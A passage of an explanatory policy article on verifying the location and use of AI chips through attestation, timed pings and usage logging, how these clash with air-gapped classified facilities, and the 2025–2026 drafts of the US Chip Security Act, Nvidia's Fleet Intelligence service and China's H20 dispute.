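# Acceptance of chip-based verification in military and classified AI facilities

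## What the mechanisms report and what a classified site forbids

Chip-based verification uses AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, to show an outside party where the chips are, how much they have computed or what software they run. The chips are a convenient point of control because a few companies produce nearly all of them and because nobody can copy a chip as easily as data or code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave most of the electronics industry unaffected.

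A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) or in attached equipment that lets someone check or limit the chip's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes 20 of them, some of which only report on a chip's use, while others restrict it. Governments have two main reasons to want the reports. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips and wants to catch diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user its export licence does not allow. And if states ever agree to limit AI development, each will want evidence that the others are complying.

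Suppose a defence ministry runs 10,000 AI chips in a secret data centre. A foreign government that licensed the export of those chips may want proof that they are still in the country, or a rival government may want proof that they have not trained a model larger than the two governments' signed agreement allows. The ministry is the host, and the government that wants proof is the verifier. Chip-based mechanisms could supply at least part of the proof, but they do so by sending a message out of the building, and the security of a classified building depends largely on controlling what leaves it.

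### Remote attestation and the root of trust

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed message that proves to someone elsewhere which chip sent it and what software that chip runs. The chip signs with a private key, a secret number that is mathematically linked to a second number, the public key. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The part of the chip that holds the private key is called the root of trust, because all the chip's signed statements depend on it.

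Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already sells this function as a security feature. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused into each graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) and a start-up process that runs only firmware signed by Nvidia.

The verifier first sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, so that the host cannot replay an old answer. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, and signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip. In Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia offers to data-centre operators, a program on the operator's server sends the signed evidence over the internet to Nvidia's attestation service, so Nvidia is the first to read it. The service compares the measurements with reference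 values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in an attestation result, which include the chip's model and unique identifier, the versions of its driver and firmware, and whether debugging functions are on. An optional field identifies the physical links between GPUs and the switches that join them. No field identifies the owner's program, data or AI model. Proving something about the owner's work would require an attestation that also covers the AI software, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as a research problem for systems with many chips.

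The scheme fails if the host can read the private key, since the host could then sign anything. Nvidia's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the feature addresses. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract the keys. Nvidia's exclusion is reasonable for the feature's ordinary purpose, which is to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. But a defence ministry owns the chips, keeps them in its own building for years and may be able to use a state laboratory.

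### Location verification and the timing calculation

Location verification usually works by timing a chip's replies to landmarks, which are servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with its private key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip delay. Whoever runs the landmarks can read the result. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the system Nvidia is developing uses Nvidia's own servers as landmarks, and that an earlier, rudimentary prototype has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chip. Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but its signals are weak inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

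The conversion from time to distance is simple. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), starts from the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds in each direction, and 2.5 × 200 = 500. The chip is therefore within 500 km of the landmark. In general:

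maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

The true distance is nearly always smaller, because the chip needs time to sign and cables do not run straight. Each landmark yields a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which used the speed of light as the limit, the measured times ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations around the world and were consistent with the true one. Two false locations remained possible, which is typical of a method that only excludes locations.

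A delay measurement over a bad route cannot rule out any location on Earth. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 milliseconds puts the chip within 35,600 km of the landmark, and no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Useful checks therefore need nearby landmarks with good connections.

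A host can make its chip seem farther away than it is by delaying each reply or sending it by a roundabout route. The longer response time enlarges the circle of possible locations, but the circle still contains the chip's real position. The host cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because the chip cannot sign a random challenge before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. Delay can therefore make the chip's location less certain but cannot rule out the real one. IAPS proposes a hard limit on response time, beyond which a chip would be treated as possibly being in a forbidden place.

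The figure of 200 km per millisecond is the speed in ordinary fibre, but a radio link comes close to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who wants a limit guaranteed by physics must use the higher figure, so the 5-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 750 km. Many schemes also estimate a likely position from typical internet delays, and these estimates are easier to fool. A host with dark fibre (private cable capacity that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet) can answer faster than the estimate assumes and so appear nearer than it is. IAPS estimated that leasing a strand between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is little for a state.

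The other qualification is that a host that has extracted the private key can load it onto a different chip near the landmark and move the real one wherever it likes. Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of a GPU race to update a counter and uses their order of arrival as a fingerprint. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of a thousandth in that time, or 2.9 milliseconds, is enough to hide a move of 290 km. The test was also too small to show that a well-equipped host could not imitate a fingerprint.

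### Usage logging

A chip's location does not show what the chip has computed. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that inspectors could use to tell them apart. With usage logging, the chip records what it has computed, or how much, so that someone can check later.

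O'Gara and colleagues describe how a simple version would work. Meters on the chip count something that tracks computation, such as clock cycles, energy or transfers to memory. A protected part of the chip collects the counts and signs them with the chip's private key, and the verifier checks the signature with a public key received beforehand. Sometimes the verifier needs only a total. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need at least 116 days of continuous work to reach that threshold. Signed totals well below it would show that those chips had not done enough computation to train such a model, without disclosing dates or tasks.

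The host may own other chips, so it can split a training run across several sites, or submit accurate logs from some machines and none from the rest. A verifier therefore needs a reliable count of chips as well as a log from each. To learn what kind of work the chips did, the verifier also needs more than totals. Software could recognise large training runs by their steady, near-peak activity and heavy traffic between chips, but the measurements it would need describe the host's operations in some detail. Nertney and Mandakolathur, engineers at Nvidia, write that the chips switch off their performance counters in full confidential mode because an observer could use the counters to infer what the device is doing. Detailed logging would have to collect, under seal, much the same information that the secure mode suppresses.

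### What a classified site requires

The US rules are partly public. Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, or SCIFs, under Intelligence Community Directive 705. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) accompanies the directive. Companies that hold classified information for the government follow part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the NISPOM rule. A contractor that processes classified information on its own system must appoint a security manager for that system who is eligible for access to the most highly classified information on it. A contractor that stores classified material must also run a system to deter and detect people bringing it in or taking it out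 without authorisation. A usage log from a secret project would probably count as classified until an official with the authority to release it decided otherwise.

The most obvious obstacle to chip-based verification is the air gap, the separation of a computer network from all outside networks. The most sensitive US systems have no ordinary connection to the public internet, and classified networks that link distant sites use government-approved encryption. Information can still leave through set procedures, such as having an authorised person review a file and carry it out on a disk, but the air gap prevents a chip from responding automatically to an outside party's server.

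Approval takes longer to deal with. A government official authorises a classified system, based on its documented configuration, before it handles secrets. Adding a new device, or a new function to an existing one, can mean that the authorisation has to be reconsidered. For monitoring equipment, the host's check that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets is called certification. The verifier also checks that the equipment is genuine and reports accurately, which is called authentication. The two checks conflict because a host who is allowed to open and alter a device to certify it could also alter what it reports.

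Electronic equipment also gives off faint, unintended radio and electrical emissions from which an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these emissions. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* explains that an accrediting officer and the site's security manager evaluate each facility's risks, while a certified TEMPEST specialist directs the shielding. Deliberate transmitters face even tighter limits, and staff ordinarily leave phones and smart watches outside. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links as a more accurate alternative to the internet for location checks, but a satellite link needs an antenna, and the antenna's cable would have to pass through the shielding.

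Host and supplier conflict most directly over control of firmware updates. The host, as operator of a classified site, wants to examine an update before installing it and to be able to refuse it. Delay-based location checks would reach existing chips as a firmware update. The host can decline it but cannot write its own version, because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The verifier wants to stop the host from going back to old firmware with known vulnerabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that H100 chips appear to have some protection against such rollback, though probably not enough. But a host that came to distrust a new version would want to roll back.

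### What each mechanism reveals

The table gives the likely disclosures if the ministry in the example agreed to each mechanism in its plain form.

| Mechanism | Site's existence and place | Size | Timing of operations | Kind of work | Behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A region, roughly 10 to 1,000 km across | Yes, if every chip answers | When chips are online | No | No, unless a trusted landmark stands inside |
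| Usage logging | Not from the log alone | Yes, if the logs are complete | Yes with time stamps, hardly at all from one total | Little from totals, much from detailed counters | Yes, if someone carries the records out |
| Remote attestation | Not from the message, though its network address may give the site away | Yes, by counting unique identifiers | The moment of each report | Driver and firmware versions | Yes, with reference data on site |

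Location verification is the mechanism least suited to an air-gapped site because it infers a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies. A signed log is still valid if a courier carries it out of the building a week late, but a timed reply that leaves on a disk an hour late is consistent with any place on Earth. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air-gapped data centres among their open questions. A landmark inside the fence could be one solution, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observes that a landmark very close to a chip can locate it very precisely. But the verifier has to know where the landmark is, so an inspector has to visit or the host has to disclose the site, and the host's engineers could tamper with a landmark on the host's ground.

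The same paper offers a less intrusive variant for connected sites. The chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its own position and then issues only a signed statement that it is in an allowable area. The host would not have to disclose even the coarse measurement, but the chips would need to be far more resistant to tampering than present ones.

Attestation can work across an air gap if someone carries the nonce in and the signed answer out by hand. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a way to check the answer on the customer's own machine, but the check still needs reference values and certificate revocation data from Nvidia's cloud. For air-gapped systems, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of that data on the premises and requires an agreement with Nvidia. This lets the host confirm that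 its chips are genuine, but a foreign verifier learns nothing until a record leaves the building.

Aggregated data can reveal sensitive information about a military site. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes, without names. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that military bases in Syria and Afghanistan stood out on it, because soldiers were almost the only people there who recorded their runs. Their routes traced perimeters and internal roads. That August the Pentagon barred its personnel from using location functions on their devices in operational areas. Strava's data came from satellite positioning accurate to metres, whereas a timing check that places a chip somewhere within 500 km would not expose a perimeter. But if ten thousand chips answered through one network address in a region with no known data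 centre, an analyst would infer that a large site exists there. If all of them suddenly stopped answering, the analyst would infer that something at the site had changed.

### Four separate fears

People arguing about these mechanisms tend to use the word "backdoor" for several different objections, though it properly means hidden access to a device that its owner does not know of or cannot control. Chinese officials raised several of these objections at once when they questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip in 2025. It helps to separate the objections, because a remedy for one often does not address another.

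The table describes the fear that information will leak. The host may object even if it knows exactly what the mechanism sends. The remedy is to send less, such as one total instead of a daily record, or a yes or no from an information barrier. An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical sensitive facility that proves it is analysing data and not training a powerful model on it, without revealing anything more. The proof holds only if nobody can take the data elsewhere for processing.

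Fears of remote shutdown concern a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device from afar. Location reporting does not require one. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* stresses that neither delay-based checks nor the Chip Security Act, the bill in Congress that would mandate location verification on exported chips, involves a kill switch. The fear still has a basis, because some advocates of reporting have discussed shutdown as a later step. IAPS wrote that regulators could in future lock down or throttle chips in restricted places. An air gap blocks a shutdown command, but it does not stop a licence from expiring. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that, without any network connection, stop or slow down after a set amount of computation unless they receive a new cryptographic licence. A defence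 ministry with such chips would depend on the licensor's goodwill during a war.

Verification can also create a new weakness that third parties could exploit, even if the verifier is entirely honest. Every added function means more code, and a channel meant for one party may admit another. Servers already contain one such channel in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection through which technicians can reach everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects could be "catastrophic" if an attacker gained access to it, and Nvidia's chips block the paths from it to customers' data. A register of where every advanced chip is located would be another target for intelligence services. Independent review of the code reduces this risk, and an air gap reduces it much further but removes the live connection that location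 checks need.

A ministry outside the United States that runs Nvidia chips already relies on Nvidia for the key in the root of trust, every firmware update and the reference data for checking that its chips are sound. Dropping location verification would not remove this dependence, although a mandate might make foreign buyers think harder about it. Transformer reports the argument that tracked chips could push them towards suppliers such as Huawei. A state that makes its own chips avoids the dependence, but its rivals would then have to trust signatures from a root of trust built by that state's own industry, and they would have little reason to.

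## The US Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some reliable way to check whether AI chips that American companies sell abroad have ended up in forbidden countries. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling to China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with a researcher who has studied the problem, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. But the bill covers exports to all buyers, including defence ministries.

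### From start-up locks to location checks

In the spring of 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist and chip designer, described an early version of the bill to Reuters. He wanted regulators to write rules for tracking the location of chips after their sale and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The second requirement would have been close to a kill switch, because buyers would have depended on the licensor whenever their chips restarted.

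Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May without the lock that Foster had proposed. A week later eight House members from both parties introduced a House version, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. The bill could still have led to Foster's idea, because Commerce would have had to study how to modify the functioning of illegally acquired chips, along with "workload verification", which means checking what a chip computes. If Commerce then judged any further mechanism appropriate, it would have had two years to require it. A foreign buyer could reasonably have expected usage logging and remote shutdown to follow the location check.

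Ten weeks later, a redraft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, added a list of ways to comply and a clause against interpreting the bill as requiring kill switches. In the same month, *America's AI Action Plan*, from the White House, recommended only that the Commerce Department and two White House bodies explore location verification features with industry, as a way to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan also called for new security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, but did not connect these standards to location verification.

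The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In June Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the House bill, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add the Act to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Sponsors often try to attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year.

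### The position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the Act was not law, and Congress had not decided whether to include it in the final defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers had moved in July to add it to the defence bill with two other export-control measures aimed at China, and that Beijing objected. By mid-October the full House had passed one version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. A month later the three chip measures were still only being considered for the Senate's bill, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

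The latest development favours the sponsors. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. The Senate had referred Cotton's bill to that committee in 2025, so Scott's opposition could have seriously obstructed it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. If the negotiators leave the Act out, the separate House and Senate bills will expire with the current Congress in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

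Huizenga's amendment is therefore a proposal, though a detailed one, and its timetable is slow. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to give Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by July 2027 and draft regulations by September. The requirement would have to be in force by December 2027. Commerce would then assess possible improvements by the end of 2028 and could make them compulsory as late as 2030. Rehman, who supports the bill's aim, argues that these periods are far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

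### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the three full texts. "Geofencing" means making a chip work only in permitted places.

| Clause | U.S. Senate bill, May 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives draft, July 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
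| Time to impose it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Permitted mechanisms | Any technical or physical mechanism, with no examples | On-site audits, company certifications, timed pings, or others that verify location | On-site audits, attestations by companies or other reliable entities, timed pings, or others that show no diversion |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | No direction to Commerce to require them | No direction to Commerce to require them |
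| Hardware changes | No clause | No direction to require hardware-based location checks | No direction to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware |
| Waiver | None | If foreign competition persists after a special export rule, with 7 days' notice to Congress | If Commerce makes three findings, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Defense Secretary | Coordinates with Commerce on later studies | No named role | Commerce must consult on the main decisions |
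| Chips in the United States | No clause | No clause | No direction to apply the rules to them |

For a secret site, the most important change is in what the check must establish. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that Commerce adds. Japan's defence ministry could in principle show that its chips are not in such a country without naming the city they are in. The new wording would suit a chip that issues only a signed statement that it is in an allowable area, if engineers can make one sufficiently resistant to tampering. But all three texts also allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The June amendment lets Commerce demand information for that record from, among others, anyone involved in a chip's design, distribution or physical security. Commerce might therefore still record where a ministry's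 data centre is, even if the chips themselves revealed very little.

The strength of the obligation has also changed since March. The committee text that Rehman quotes required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires only what Commerce recommends in its own report, and those recommendations must be technically feasible and cost-effective. Commerce may also set different mechanisms for different regions and parties. It could therefore impose lighter requirements on allied militaries, but it would have no specific obligation to accommodate them.

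The Chip Security Act offers less protection against kill switches than its supporters claim. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as a direction to Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning. Commerce already has broad powers over export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the June amendment preserves its other enforcement authority. If Commerce tried to require a start-up lock as a licence condition, its lawyers could not rely on the Chip Security Act, but they might well rely on the older law. The clause also covers mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but between July 2025 and June 2026 the drafters inserted "meaningfully" before "undermine". A classified site's accreditor, who may reject equipment over a small weakness, would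 probably want a stricter test.

The hardware clause changed similarly. The 2025 draft covered any "hardware-based" location check, which might have included one that relies on the secret key already built into a chip. The 2026 wording covers only physical changes, so a firmware update that uses the existing root of trust would be acceptable.

The waiver protects Nvidia's market share against foreign rivals and would be of little use to a ministry whose only argument is secrecy. To grant it, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. The wording joins these findings with "and", so a security objection alone would not be enough. Commerce would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis.

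Cotton's bill had Commerce and the Defense Secretary coordinate on studies of further mechanisms. The July 2025 draft removed the Defense Secretary, and the June amendment restored the position with a broader but weaker role. Commerce must now consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy about the initial study, the requirement itself, later improvements and any waiver, but none of them has a veto.

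### Chips inside the United States

The last row of the table covers American classified sites. Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to apply its rules to covered chips in the United States. Negotiators may remove that provision, but this would have little effect on US sites, because in all three texts the requirement applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to an intelligence agency in Virginia.

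The exemption does not guarantee that the chip in Virginia lacks the tracking function. A manufacturer has good commercial reasons to maintain one version of its firmware for all customers. If Nvidia added location checks for export customers in a general update, a US classified site would receive the same code and would have to examine it like any other new function, even if nobody pinged the chips. To satisfy a security officer, the exemption would have to let the site obtain firmware without the function, and the amendment has no such provision.

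Foreign governments can also read the sentence as an admission that the United States would be asking allied ministries to accept audits or pings that it does not impose on its own. Washington can fairly reply that a chip in Virginia has not been exported and so cannot have been diverted abroad. That answer works for export control, but it would not apply to an agreement to limit AI development, where each side would want to check the other's domestic chips.

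### Three facilities under the June amendment

An allied defence ministry might buy 10,000 Nvidia chips for an air-gapped data centre. The Act would cover the chips because they are exports, but timed pings could not reach them. If Commerce relied on pings alone and also used its option to require reports whenever a check fails to rule out diversion, every round of checks would produce 10,000 reportable failures.

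An on-site audit would solve the technical problem, and CAIS Action Fund presents audits as the provision that protects air-gapped data centres. But an auditor has to know where the building is, enter it and count the chips, so an audit would reveal more to the auditor than a ping reveals to a landmark server. The amendment refers only to "periodic" audits. It does not specify who the auditor would be, what security clearance they would need or whether the ministry could cover sensitive equipment before the visit. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. But the ministry would want plenty of notice to vet the inspectors and put away secret material.

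The ministry would probably prefer attestation. In the Act this means a periodic statement by a responsible organisation that all the chips are accounted for, not the cryptographic message from a chip that engineers call remote attestation. The July 2025 draft accepted such statements only from companies with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June amendment adds any entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could be the ministry itself or a cleared local contractor. But the same sentence allows attestation only if an American company continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. It is unclear whether that condition still applies when the reliable entity is not American. If it does, the ministry would have to let an American company run its secret data centre, rather than only sign a statement. This could decide whether the ministry finds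 the Act tolerable, and a few extra words in the final text would remove the ambiguity.

The amendment directs Commerce to be flexible in countries whose data-localisation or privacy laws call for a different approach. It does not mention official secrets, so the ministry would have to rely on Commerce's general power to vary the mechanisms by party.

Read literally, the June amendment would cover chips that the Pentagon ships to a secure room on a US base in Germany, but not identical chips in Virginia. Export law generally treats sending an item out of the country as an export even if the recipient is American. Existing regulations exempt many shipments to US government agencies from needing a licence, but the amendment's requirement applies to the export itself, whether or not it needs a licence, and there is no clause for US forces abroad. Commerce could fix this fairly easily, for example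 by treating the Pentagon as a reliable entity and accepting its own inventory, and the Defense Secretary could ask for that during the consultations. The decision would still be up to Commerce, and until it agreed, the base would be under the same rule as a foreign customer.

The third buyer is a commercial cloud company in Shanghai that holds a licence for 1,000 advanced chips. China is under a US arms embargo, which makes it a destination of concern, but these chips are there legally. Commerce therefore learns nothing from a ping that places them in China. Pings might well reveal a transfer to a military laboratory in Beijing, more than 1,000 km away, but they would probably miss a transfer across Shanghai. It is also doubtful whether a transfer between two users in China counts as diversion "to" a destination of concern. Cotton's bill was clearer on this point, because it required licence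 holders to report credible information that a chip's location or user differed from the one in the licence application.

American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect anything in China, and no military site there is likely to admit them. A Chinese military laboratory that obtained the chips illegally would also have good reason to keep them off the internet. Commerce might notice that 1,000 chips had stopped responding, which would be a useful lead, but it would not know from this where they had gone. In such cases, the Act serves to detect possible diversion. It does not depend on the Chinese military's consent and offers the military nothing in return for verification.

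### The CSET assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough public study of whether chip tracking would work. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

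The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, would be expected to find per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario. CSET describes the cost of a ping system as feasible but "non-trivial". It recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up suspicious results.

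That ranking assumes that chips can respond to a ping. At an air-gapped site they cannot, which rules out the main method and leaves physical inspection as the only one that meets CSET's criteria. CSET advises regulators to begin by letting companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, but a defence ministry with an air-gapped site would have to choose inspection, which brings outsiders into the building. The study covers no exact equivalent of the Act's attestation option. The closest method is inventory software, which CSET found insufficiently secure. A regulator who followed CSET closely might therefore reject the option that a defence ministry would find easiest to accept.

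CSET acknowledges the limits of pings and thinks other advocates have neglected them. It considers accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) the best achievable, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a commercial data centre from a military one in the same city. Pings would produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The total volume of smuggling is also uncertain, because prosecutors and journalists can count only the schemes they have discovered, which number just over ten so far.

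CSET also recommends that one organisation should know the intended location of every chip and be responsible for checking it, even after several resales. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Both proposals make sense against smugglers, who exploit long chains of distributors and resellers. For a ministry with a secret data centre, though, the list of intended locations is itself a danger, and a third party with access to it would be another organisation that has to keep the secret.

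### Industry's objections and Foster's account

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since disputed that they are infeasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

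Foster cosponsors the Act and is the only source for the conversation, so his account is weak evidence of what Nvidia said. The technical claim has better support, because Nvidia has said publicly that its chips can already gather the necessary data, as Transformer reported. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the prototype checks on the H100 to support the Act. But a prototype run on cooperative owners' hardware does not rebut the criticism that the system is untested. Nobody has run one across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners include people trying to defeat it.

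Industry's security objections bear more directly on classified sites. Nvidia says publicly that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, a position it had to defend in Beijing in 2025. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act requires none of these and leaves the choice of technology open. It adds that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. That is true of the pings and attestations, but the June amendment also authorises Commerce to verify the location and ownership of exported chips and to keep the register. A foreign ministry would therefore be right to assume that the US government could learn where its chips are.

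Neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents say much about secret facilities. The association's reported objection is about feasibility, while supporters propose on-site audits for air-gapped sites. The June text would require Commerce, when assessing later improvements to the mechanisms, to consider the risk of new vulnerabilities and give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality. The first set of mechanisms, due within a year, would have to follow good practice in security and privacy, but the text does not explicitly set the same priorities for it.

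### Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the Chip Security Act, Nvidia built its own tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The service is free and optional, and is meant for operators who want to monitor the condition of their chips across several data centres. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program collects readings such as power use, activity, memory traffic, temperature, errors and software settings, and streams them to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can view them by site. These readings are in addition to the attestation evidence. Nvidia described the program as read-only, meaning it cannot change a chip's settings.

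Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that such data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether the service could prevent smuggling. Its position changed on 30 November 2026. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to check whether they are where they should be. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date.

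The announcement came two weeks after the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Nvidia presented the tracking requirement together with its plans for complying with new Commerce rules on remote access to chips. Location checks can therefore spread through regulation and a supplier's own terms even if the Act fails. Buyers would then lack any safeguards the Act contains, because Nvidia's own requirement has no statutory clause on kill switches and need not offer an audit as an alternative.

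Fleet Intelligence reveals much more about a military user than a ping does. Its records of power use and activity over time amount to a detailed usage log, and Nvidia receives them first. Under the June amendment, Commerce could require a chip's designer to hand over information about the chip's location and user. A foreign defence agency that rents capacity from a neocloud could reveal the pattern of its work to an American company even if it installed nothing itself. CSET's proposal for a third-party operator would at least take the location checks away from the company that sells the chips.

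The service cannot currently run in a closed network because it depends on a connection to Nvidia's portal. An air-gapped operator could presumably run the open-source program and keep the readings on its own machines, but then, as with Trust Outpost, an outside verifier would learn nothing. The November requirement so far applies to neoclouds, so a ministry that owns its chips and runs them behind an air gap does not have to install the program.

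## China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip

Beijing objected to location tracking long before Congress came close to requiring it. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The dispute shows how a rival government may react to chip-based verification, but it is hard to interpret because China was also building up its own chip industry and negotiating with Washington over trade.

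### From the April ban to the July summons

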